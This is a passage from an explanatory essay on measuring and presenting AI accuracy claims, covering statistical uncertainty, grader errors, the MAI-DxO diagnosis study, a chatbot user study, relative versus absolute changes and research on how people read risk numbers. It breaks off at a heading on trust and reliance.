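The interval is too narrow when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large, which made the test about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The supplier's tester would have the same problem with 500 questions from 50 customers.

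Asking each question several times reduces the part of the error that comes from the model's varying answers, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller shows that asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third, and that no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. Without such repetition, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, the same model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

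### When a test finds no errors

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. An evaluator who finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

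A hundred checks without an error support a claim of "below 3%", and a thousand support "below 0.3%". A claim of fewer than one error per 100,000, such as Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations, needs about 300,000 error-free checks. At five minutes each, these would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A single error among the 300,000 would raise the number needed to about 474,000.

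The rule also explains why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which fits the rule because three divided by 300 is 1%. METR's original study had about 170 tasks in total.

### Errors made by the grader

More questions don't help if the grader makes mistakes. The score that a test reports is

measured accuracy = true accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − true accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

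Suppose a grader accepts 97% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A system that is truly 99% accurate then scores 0.99 × 97% + 0.01 × 10% = 96.1%. The measured error rate is almost four times the true one, and about three-quarters of the counted errors are right answers that the grader rejected. As with SimpleQA's faulty questions, the distortion matters less for a weaker system. With the same grader, a system that is truly 60% accurate scores 62.2%.

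If people check a sample of the grades, an evaluator can estimate how often the grader accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then use both rates to calculate the true accuracy. The rule of three also needs adjusting for errors the grader misses. A grader who overlooks half of all errors has to find none in 600,000 checks, rather than 300,000, to support the same claim.

Faulty answer keys have the same effect, and they can be common. Other researchers found that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Accuracy rose significantly across the models on the cleaned set. Calibration improved too, because agents had looked overconfident when their confident, correct answers were counted as wrong.

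## Comparisons with human experts, users and earlier models

People need to compare a system with the alternative to judge whether it is worth using, even if its score was carefully measured. Suppose an electricity supplier's chatbot answers 91% of customers' questions correctly. That is an improvement if the employees who used to answer them got 85% right, but worse if they got 97% right. If customers used to wait two days for a reply, some of them would accept a few more mistakes in return for an instant one.

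Developers usually choose the comparison themselves, and it can affect the impression a result makes as much as the score does.

### An AI diagnosis system and generalist doctors

In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, an AI model plays a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft published a study of the system in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials averaged 36.1%. On 325 emergency department records, the system scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

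*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation in an earlier version of the study. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate AI model with access to the whole file reveals only what they ask for. If the file has no result for a test, this model invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was unnecessary. Another AI model marks the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if any inaccuracy would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of these marks and disagreed with five.

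The doctors worked under stricter conditions than they would in a clinic. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists from the US and UK worked alone through a text chat, spent about 12 minutes on each case, and could not use search engines or other online sources. The rule against searching was reasonable, because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But the doctors got only 20% right, and King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) that MAI-DxO's score was "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians.

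The 2026 study also tested doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park, 2026) gives the scores with and without these aids and leads with the claim that the system is up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no references (2025) | 85% | 20% | 4.3 |
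| Journal cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | about 3.7 |
| Journal cases, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO's score hardly changes from row to row. The ratio falls from more than four to less than two because the doctors do better when they have references and more typical cases. All four ratios are correct, but the last two come from conditions closer to those in which doctors work.

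Even those two rows leave out specialists. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, Syzov (2026) points out that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases as hard as those in the journal. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether it is fairer to compare such a system with one doctor or a whole hospital team. Some readers will never learn of this question. Revell's (2026) headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, specifies generalists, but Fox Business's browser-tab title for the page says "twice as well as doctors".

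Specialists might not have closed the gap. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared seven AI models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 difficult cases involving stomach and bowel symptoms. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggested a useful diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the specialists when they could use search engines and other traditional resources. The study covered only one specialty and one set of written cases, but its findings make it hard to attribute Microsoft's whole result to the choice of generalists.

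Comparisons with experts also need a reference answer, which often comes from other experts. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a systematic review, found that some studies used the diagnosis in the patient's record, others an answer written by whoever developed the case, and others the opinion of experienced clinicians. If the reference answer repeats a common mistake, a doctor who makes that mistake scores higher on the case than a system that avoids it.

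### From simulated cases to patients

The journal's editors choose cases because they are hard and instructive. None of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure a false positive rate. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone with a headache would not lose points on this test, but in a family doctor's practice it would lead to scans and biopsies for many healthy people. The emergency cases are more typical, but ICT&health describes them as admission records. If so, they leave out people the hospital examined and sent home.

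The simulation also skips some of the work that a patient and doctor normally do together, because the AI model that holds the file answers every question accurately and in clinical language. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that many tests of medical AI have this weakness, because they start after someone has turned a person's vague worry into a well-described case.

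Accuracy figures also leave out the cost of tests. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% right without Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, but it ordered an estimated $7,850 of tests per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. A version of MAI-DxO with a budget got 79.9% right for about $2,400 per case, which is more impressive than the headline accuracy. The cost estimates exclude pain, risk and waiting times, which also matter to patients.

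The study shows that the AI system correctly diagnosed far more cases than individual generalists did when both had the same simulated patients and the same way of getting information. The gaps of 47 and 33 percentage points are much too large to be explained by chance or a few grading errors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not measure what happens to patients.

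Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will get their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study will show how the system performs with real patients, including those with nothing seriously wrong. It probably won't show whether patients do better when doctors use the system, because the system's recommendations won't determine their treatment.

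### People using a chatbot

A system can be accurate when researchers test it alone and still do little for the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, which Reuters (2026) describes as ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. Each participant read a scenario, imagined being the patient at home, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

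The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
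|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | a little under half | no significant difference from people using a model |

A little under half of the control group, who did not use the chatbots, named a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups did not clearly differ in choosing what to do, which probably matters more to a patient.

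A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added some of it later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

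Roughly half of the participants who had seen a relevant condition in the conversation left it out of their answer. This is easier to understand given that the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them were correct, and participants had no good way to pick the right one.

Public summaries of the study tend to blame the chatbots. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to the chatbots' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. Both are fair but incomplete, and someone who read only these could miss that the same models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. An advertisement based on the 95% figure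 would mislead people much more than either summary.

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper ways to predict how well people will do with an AI model. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to the participants' results. AI models that played patients in place of the participants got better scores than real people did, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. This is a reason for caution about MAI-DxO's simulated patients too, although doctors rather than the public may end up operating that system. Doctors don't always get the full benefit of an accurate model either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with an AI model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

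The study is limited because its participants were acting and its models are old. A person who is really ill knows the symptoms first-hand and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or confused. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model that asks better questions might lose less of its accuracy in conversation.

More recent evidence, though not a repeat of the experiment, suggests that the problem persists. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

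### Earlier models and "half the errors"

The same improvement over a developer's last model can look large as a relative change (a proportion of the earlier rate) and small as an absolute change (a number of cases per hundred). A model that goes from 98% to 99% correct makes half as many errors, but it gives one more right answer in 100.

| Change in accuracy | More right answers per 100 | Relative change in errors | Relative change in right answers |
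|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 99% | 1 | −50% | +1% |
| 60% to 80% | 20 | −50% | +33% |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | −1% | +100% |

"Half the errors" describes both of the first two rows, although the second improvement is 20 times as large in absolute terms. A developer who wants an impressive number can report the change in errors when accuracy is high and the change in correct answers when it is low. In the last row, for example, "twice as accurate" would be true, but the model still fails 98 times in 100.

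A relative change can also rest on very few cases. On a test of 500 questions, going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, but only from ten to five, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Readers sometimes cannot work out an absolute change from published figures. For example, Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a relative drop of about 45%, but the absolute change in wrong answers depends on how many questions each model failed to answer correctly. If both models were right on 60% of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 37 in 100 to 20. If both were right on 90%, wrong answers fell from about 9 in 100 to 5.

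Microsoft's results can be compared with those of the AI model on its own. According to Syzov's article, GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases without MAI-DxO and about four points more with it. That is about four more correct diagnoses per 100 cases and about a fifth fewer errors, with a saving of roughly $3,000 per case. So most of the system's lead over the doctors came from OpenAI's model, and Microsoft's addition made it somewhat more accurate and much cheaper. The addition improved accuracy more with GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, raising it from 72% to almost 87%. That is about 15 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases and eliminates slightly over half the errors.

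On the emergency cases, though, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO, so the claim "half the errors" would have been true for one set of cases and badly wrong for the other.

A relative figure is mainly useful for applying a result to a new setting. If a supplier's staff correct 400 chatbot mistakes a month, and a new version makes half as many errors in the developer's test, they can expect to correct about 200 without knowing the developer's own error rate. But the estimate works only if the new version also removes about half of the errors that this supplier's customers run into, and a developer can't promise that from a single test.

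The absolute change is more useful for deciding whether to upgrade. When accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, a customer with one question gains a 1 in 100 chance of a better answer, and may reasonably prefer the older version if it is free. A bank that processes a million payments a month would avoid 10,000 errors a month. Publishing both error rates, as in "errors fell from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100", lets both the customer and the bank calculate what they need. Experiments on how people read relative and absolute changes also support this practice.

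The choice of test questions can also make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a model gets each question wrong 10% of the time, at random, and a tester collects 100 questions that it has just failed. If the same model tries them again, it will fail about ten, and a developer could announce 90% fewer errors without having changed anything. The effect is smaller when a model always fails the same questions, but testing a new model on the old one's recorded failures will still tend to favor the new one. A fair comparison uses new runs of both models on questions chosen without regard to either model's mistakes.

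### What people would do without AI

For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, the most relevant comparison is often with what they would do otherwise, which might be to search the web, wait three weeks for an appointment, or do nothing. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice from chatbots, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The chatbot's answers may therefore determine whether these people see a doctor.

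A chatbot with the same error rate can then help or harm, depending on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 people have symptoms that need emergency care, and a chatbot correctly sends 50 of them to hospital. If 30 would have gone without it, it has helped 20 people. If 80 would have gone, it has kept 30 away. ChatGPT Health sent fewer than half of the emergencies to hospital, but this result doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Bean and colleagues found that people, with or without a chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, so we can't assume that everyone would otherwise have made the right choice.

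The study by Bean and colleagues is unusually useful for this comparison because it had a control group. In a public summary, they conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That goes a little beyond the results, since the control group and the group using AI were about equally good at choosing what to do. The conclusion also applies only to people who can search the web and have a health service to call. The study didn't include a comparison for people who can't easily do either.

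### Human error rates

Defenders of AI often complain that reports of its errors leave out how often people make the same mistakes. The complaint has some merit. An article that says a chatbot chose the wrong course of action in 44% of medical scenarios can mislead readers if it omits that most people without a chatbot also chose wrongly. *DxDirector*, a paper on an AI system for diagnosis, puts the misdiagnosis rate in clinical practice at close to 20%.

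But a human error rate can mislead as much as giving none, unless it comes from the same cases and the same marking as the AI system's. The doctors in Microsoft's study got 64% of the journal cases wrong, even with references, so those cases are evidently much harder than ordinary practice. Comparing MAI-DxO's 17% error rate on them with that 20% would therefore be unfair to the AI system. It would be unfair to doctors to compare their errors in real clinics with an AI system's errors on easy exam questions.

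Even if a chatbot and doctors have the same error rate on the same cases, their errors may not have the same consequences. Suppose doctors miss a certain disease 20% of the time, independently of one another. A patient who sees two doctors has only a 4% chance that both will miss it. If a chatbot is 80% accurate because it always misses one disease in five, a second conversation won't help anyone who has one of those diseases, and everyone who relies on the same model will get the same wrong answer. People may also find the chatbot's errors harder to spot, because a doctor who is unsure will often sound unsure or call a colleague, while a chatbot can state a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

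Doctors' mistakes aren't independent either, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A model also doesn't always make the same mistake with every user, as the two participants who got opposite advice about a brain haemorrhage show. A developer who finds a shared error may be able to correct it for every user at once, but until someone finds it, the error can affect far more people than any one doctor will treat.

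## Which number formats people understand

A figure that measures the right thing on the right cases can still mislead if people misread it, and how often they do depends partly on the format. "91% accurate" and "wrong 9 times in 100" describe the same test result, but readers may react to them differently. Psychologists and medical researchers have compared such formats for decades, almost always using health risks.

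### The mammography problem

Suppose 1% of the 40-year-old women who attend routine breast screening have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of those without it. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1982 study in which physicians estimated a test's positive predictive value, the share of women testing positive who have cancer. The correct answer was 7.8%, but 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. The study's author argued that they had confused it with the share of women with cancer who test positive.

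In the mid-1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems of this kind in natural frequencies, which are counts from one concrete group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 get a positive result. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also get a positive result. So 8 of the 103 women (8 + 95) with a positive result have cancer. Almost half of the students solved problems in this form.

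Counts make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. False alarms outnumber correct alerts by 95 to 8 because so few of the women have cancer. This is harder to see from the percentages because the 80% and the 9.6% refer to groups of very different sizes, and the reader has to account for those sizes.

Doctors also do better with counts than with percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 experienced physicians a similar problem about bowel cancer screening, where the right answer is about 5%. Of the 24 who saw percentages, one got it right or came close, and the group's answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Of the 24 who saw counts, 16 got it right.

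Results from a wider range of studies are less impressive. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis of twenty years of research. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that about 4% of people solved the Bayesian reasoning problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters still failed with the better format.

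Recent online studies found even lower rates. In *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, Pighin, Filimon and Tentori (2024) gave problems in natural frequencies to 2,238 people across three preregistered studies. The shares of correct answers were 17.2%, 17.4% and 14.3%. Participants in the second study chose from a list of answers, but did no better than those in the first, who had to work out the answer themselves.

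### Why counts are not enough

Weber and colleagues asked people to write down their calculations and found that many turned the counts back into percentages. They then needed Bayes' formula, which they could have avoided by using the counts. The researchers suspect this is habit, since German schoolbooks tend to solve such problems with probabilities even when the problem gives counts.

Other people ignored the test result. In the first of the three online studies, 19% of participants gave the base rate as their answer. Someone who did this with the insurance program would think a flagged claim had a 1% chance of being fraudulent, when the true figure is about 7%. So readers can underestimate an alert as well as overestimate it, and a general warning that alerts are often wrong would make the underestimate worse.

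Training helps. Hoffrage and colleagues taught people to use natural frequencies on simple problems and then gave them harder ones. Participants correctly solved 81% of the problems that involved two tests and 40% of those in which one test had three possible results. The review *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) concludes that people can learn and retain this skill with either counts or probabilities, and notes that people who are better with numbers solve more of the problems. Training is an option for police or university staff who act on alerts, but not for people reading a newspaper headline.

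Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some think the human mind is better suited to counts because people experience events one at a time. Others think counts work only because they clearly show how one group is part of another, so any format that did this would work as well. For anyone publishing test results, both theories lead to much the same advice, which is to show each group as part of a larger one.

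### Two tests in a row

Counts become awkward when a second test follows the first. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared counts with odds in a trial with 167 medical students and 162 psychology students. Every student solved the problems in both formats, in random order. The problems used the mammography numbers but described a test for a virus.

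In the odds format, the students read that the odds of infection were 10 to 990 and that a positive result multiplied them by 8. The odds are therefore 80 to 990 after one positive result and 640 to 990, or about 39%, after two. In the other format, the students had to convert "8 out of 10" and "95 out of 990" to percentages, then apply these to the 8 infected and 95 uninfected people who test positive once. About 6 of the 15 people who test positive twice are infected.

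| Share of students who got the right answer | Natural frequencies | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| After two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Odds therefore worked better for two tests, although nearly nine in ten students still failed. Students found odds harder to understand, but rated the same test as more accurate when they saw it in that format. A company could exploit this by choosing the format that makes its detector look better.

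The calculation also assumes that the two tests make their errors independently. This assumption would often be wrong for two AI detectors trained on similar text, because both might flag the same honest student.

### Giving readers the answer

If most medical students can't work out a positive predictive value in either format, a publisher shouldn't expect the public to do it. The insurer can write "Of every 107 claims the program flags, 8 are fraudulent", so that readers only need to understand a proportion and don't have to calculate anything.

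However, the answer holds for only one base rate. A company that sells to customers with different base rates would need a table of answers, like the earlier one for the essay detector. Choosing the right row still takes some thought, but much less than using Bayes' formula.

### How Making Numbers Meaningful graded the evidence

Most public claims about AI give one rate or compare two, rather than posing a Bayesian problem. The largest body of evidence on such numbers comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of systematic reviews published in 2025. The reviewers looked for experiments up to 2020 that compared at least two ways of presenting health numbers to people without medical training. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports 1,119 separate findings from 316 papers on probabilities.

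A finding is the result of one comparison between formats, for one task and one outcome. For example, an experiment might produce one finding about how large a risk seemed and another about whether people remembered it. Two experts gave each finding a credibility score from 1 to 10, based on such things as the sample size, the statistical methods and the fairness of the comparison. The team then graded the evidence behind each conclusion:

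- Strong evidence needs highly consistent findings, including at least some of high credibility.
- Moderate evidence is either consistent but less credible, or more credible but less consistent.
- Weak evidence may be a single highly credible finding, or several moderately credible ones that only partly agree.
- Evidence is insufficient if the findings conflict or there are too few good ones.

These grades are easy to misread. "Strong" describes how sure the reviewers are that a format makes a difference, or that it makes none, not how big the difference is. A strong grade can rest on as few as two findings. The credibility scores are overall judgements by a small group of experts, and the reviewers acknowledge that others might not reproduce them exactly.

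The main results on how people perceive numbers come from two of the reviews. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers single probabilities, and *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers differences between two probabilities.

| Comparison | Effect on readers | Evidence |
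|---|---|---|
| "10 in 100" instead of "10%" | The event seems equally likely | Strong |
| "1 in 10" instead of "10%" | The event seems more likely | Strong |
| "Common" instead of the official range for that word | The event seems more likely | Strong |
| A grid showing the whole group instead of a number | The event seems less likely | Strong |
| A picture of only the people affected instead of a number | The event seems more likely | Strong |
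| "90% succeed" instead of "10% fail" | Success seems more likely | Strong |
| Adding stories about people who had the event | The event seems more likely | Moderate |
| "Halves the risk" instead of the two risks | The treatment seems more effective | Strong |

### Percentages, "1 in X" and words

Changing "91% accurate" to "91 in 100 correct" probably won't affect how accurate a system seems, because both give the reader the same information. The advantage of natural frequencies over percentages comes from presenting several linked counts, as in the mammography problem, and Ancker and colleagues use the term only for those.

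In 16 of 22 findings, people thought a risk was larger, or worried about it more, when they read it as "1 in X", at least in some conditions. Writing that "one answer in ten" is wrong will therefore tend to alarm readers more than writing that "10%" of answers are wrong.

The "1 in X" format also makes comparisons harder, because a larger X means a smaller risk. The National Physical Laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 passers-by with a short watchlist and one per 5,700 with a long one. These rates are easier to compare as about 2 and 18 per 100,000. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match.

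People often misjudge how likely something is when it is described in words without numbers. For medicine leaflets, the European Commission defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. Twelve highly credible findings show that people think side effects are more likely, or worry about them more, when they read the official words instead of the numbers. When words such as "rare" are used outside this scale, people may overestimate or underestimate the likelihood.

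*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment that compared words alone with words plus numbers. People who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates of risk, especially for unlikely side effects. The effect was large, with format accounting for about 36% of the variation in estimates that the experiment's other factors did not explain. If a developer says only that serious errors are "rare", some readers may likewise guess a much higher rate than the developer means. Adding the number would help the developer too, if the rate is really low.

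A number doesn't need many digits. In one large study in the reviews, people trusted a percentage most when it had no more than one decimal place and remembered it best as a whole number. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single study, but decimals are seldom justified anyway when the margin of error is a percentage point or more, as it was for Google's AI Overviews.

### Grids of figures

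An icon array is a grid of small figures, some of them coloured to show how many people an event affects. To show that a chatbot is wrong 9 times in 100, a designer could draw 100 speech bubbles and colour 9 of them. Such a grid tends to make a risk seem smaller than the number alone does. Drawing only the 9 wrong answers would make the risk seem larger.

Strong evidence shows that adding a complete grid to "9 in 100" doesn't change how likely the event seems, but readers may find the grid easier to understand. *Too Worried to Judge* reports that participants in an experiment on breast cancer and high blood pressure rated icons as easier to understand than written frequencies. The format explained about 8% of the remaining variation in these ratings, much less than in the cancer treatment experiment. People also remember grids of human figures better than grids of blocks. The evidence for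 this is strong, though it comes from only two findings.

Grids don't suit very small rates. Showing the Metropolitan Police's rate of ten false alerts among 3.1 million faces would take a grid of about 315,000 figures with one coloured. A grid of only the alerts would take 208 figures, with one coloured for a false alert. The designer therefore has to choose the denominator before drawing the grid.

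A company could instead build an interactive chart in which customers enter their own base rate and see what share of alerts would be right, but *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* concludes that research so far can't support a recommendation.

### Success rates and failure rates

An accuracy figure is a success rate. In all eleven health research findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people thought success more likely when they read the success rate instead of the failure rate. "91% accurate" will therefore probably impress people more than "wrong 9% of the time". The evidence is less consistent for bad outcomes, such as death or side effects. Stating the chance that they happen, rather than the chance that they don't, made them seem more likely in four findings but made no difference in four others.

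The simplest remedy is to give both the accuracy rate and the error rate, as in "right 91 times in 100 and wrong 9 times". A publisher with room for only one should consider what readers have to decide. Readers deciding how carefully to check the answers need the error rate.

Stories can also change how readers see a rate. In three of four findings, anecdotes about people who suffered an event made the event seem more likely to readers, even though they also had the actual figure. News reports about AI often begin with a striking mistake, as a New York Times report did with Google's answer about Hulk Hogan. The mistake was real and relevant, but it may have influenced readers more than the 91% figure further down.

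### Relative and absolute changes

People find a treatment more persuasive when they read the relative change in risk than when they read the risks before and after. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more willing to take a treatment or other action when they read, for example, that it halved their risk than when they read that it cut their risk from 10% to 5%. The other three findings showed no clear difference.

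Adding the absolute figures may not remove this effect. Benda and colleagues list messages that combine a relative reduction with other statistics among the more persuasive ones. They also describe a highly credible experiment in which people thought a treatment was more effective when the relative reduction was added to the two percentages. So an improvement will probably still seem bigger if a developer writes that errors "fell by half, from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100" than if the developer gives only the two rates.

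Medical researchers sometimes use the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a treatment for one to benefit. The equivalent for this AI system would be "one more correct answer for every 100 questions". In six of seven findings, the number-needed-to-treat format made people less willing to act than most other formats did. It is accurate, but developers are unlikely to use it in advertisements.

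Ancker and colleagues point out that no gold standard exists for how large a probability should seem, so these findings don't show which reaction is right. A bank with a million payments a month and a customer with one question can reasonably react differently to "half the errors".

### What people think and what they do

Researchers know much more about how large a risk seems to people than about how people act on it. Ancker and colleagues reviewed findings on single probabilities, of which 282 concern perceptions or feelings and 67 concern behaviour or intentions. Most of the 67 rely on what people said they did or would do. A format that makes an AI system seem less accurate may therefore have little effect on how people use it.

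For AI, the most useful outcome to measure would be appropriate reliance, meaning that people use correct outputs and reject wrong ones. The reviews sort results into ten kinds of outcome, including recall, trust and preference, but not appropriate reliance. Someone using a chatbot has to decide whether to rely on each answer, while a patient who reads about a side effect usually has one decision to make.

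Asking people which format they like isn't a good substitute. The reviewers found that people generally prefer numbers, with or without words, to words alone, but their other preferences vary from study to study.

### Ranges and hedges

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether people stop trusting a number when they learn how uncertain it is, as publishers sometimes worry. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw a numerical range around the figure, and others read that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

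The health research is less clear. Ancker and colleagues found five studies of uncertainty and trust, and judged the evidence insufficient. In one study, people found an estimate less credible when it had a wide confidence interval, but not when it had a narrow one. In two others, intervals made no difference. In five of twelve findings, showing uncertainty made a risk seem larger or more worrying. Weak evidence suggests that people answer questions about a single number more accurately than questions about a range.

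A fall in trust isn't always bad. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from under two hours to over twenty, and readers who trust the estimate less after seeing that interval have understood it. The numbers also let readers tell a wide interval from a narrow one, which they couldn't do if METR had written only that the true figure might be higher or lower.

Readers may misread an interval such as "91% accurate, plus or minus 1.4 points" as a promise about their own questions, so publishers need to explain that it covers only chance variation among similar test questions.

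### From health risks to AI

How people read numbers probably doesn't depend much on the subject. Pighin and colleagues gave people matched problems about medicine, everyday life and an imaginary planet. They did equally poorly on the medical and everyday problems and only slightly better on those about the imaginary planet. So if "1 in 10" sounds larger than "10%" for side effects, it probably does for a chatbot's errors too.

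*Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior* describes a partial exception, a problem about internet security that about 14.5% of people answered correctly whether the figures were percentages or natural frequencies. The researchers blame a vaguely worded question, which asked for a "likelihood" and drew replies such as "not likely". Natural frequencies may therefore not help if the question doesn't ask for a count.

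A larger difference is in what the numbers describe. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write information for patients, warns against the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because readers can't tell whom the figure applies to. It recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" instead. A patient can find out from a doctor whether they have pre-diabetes, and the figure will probably still be about right next year.

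AI users often can't place themselves in a group like this. How often the electricity supplier's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer depends on what they ask, and the supplier may replace the model next month. A comparable sentence would be "In March, this version answered 60 of every 100 questions about disputed bills correctly." That is longer than "91% accurate", and the health studies can't show whether people would read it to the end.

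People also use AI far more often than they make most medical decisions. At a 9% error rate, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day gets about 13 wrong answers a week. The weekly count may mean more to them than the percentage, but it is accurate only if their questions are about as hard as those in the test.

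## How people respond to accuracy claims and warnings about AI

The research on health risks mostly measured how large a number seemed to people. Researchers who study AI users have also recorded what people do, particularly whether they follow a system's advice after reading how accurate it is.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

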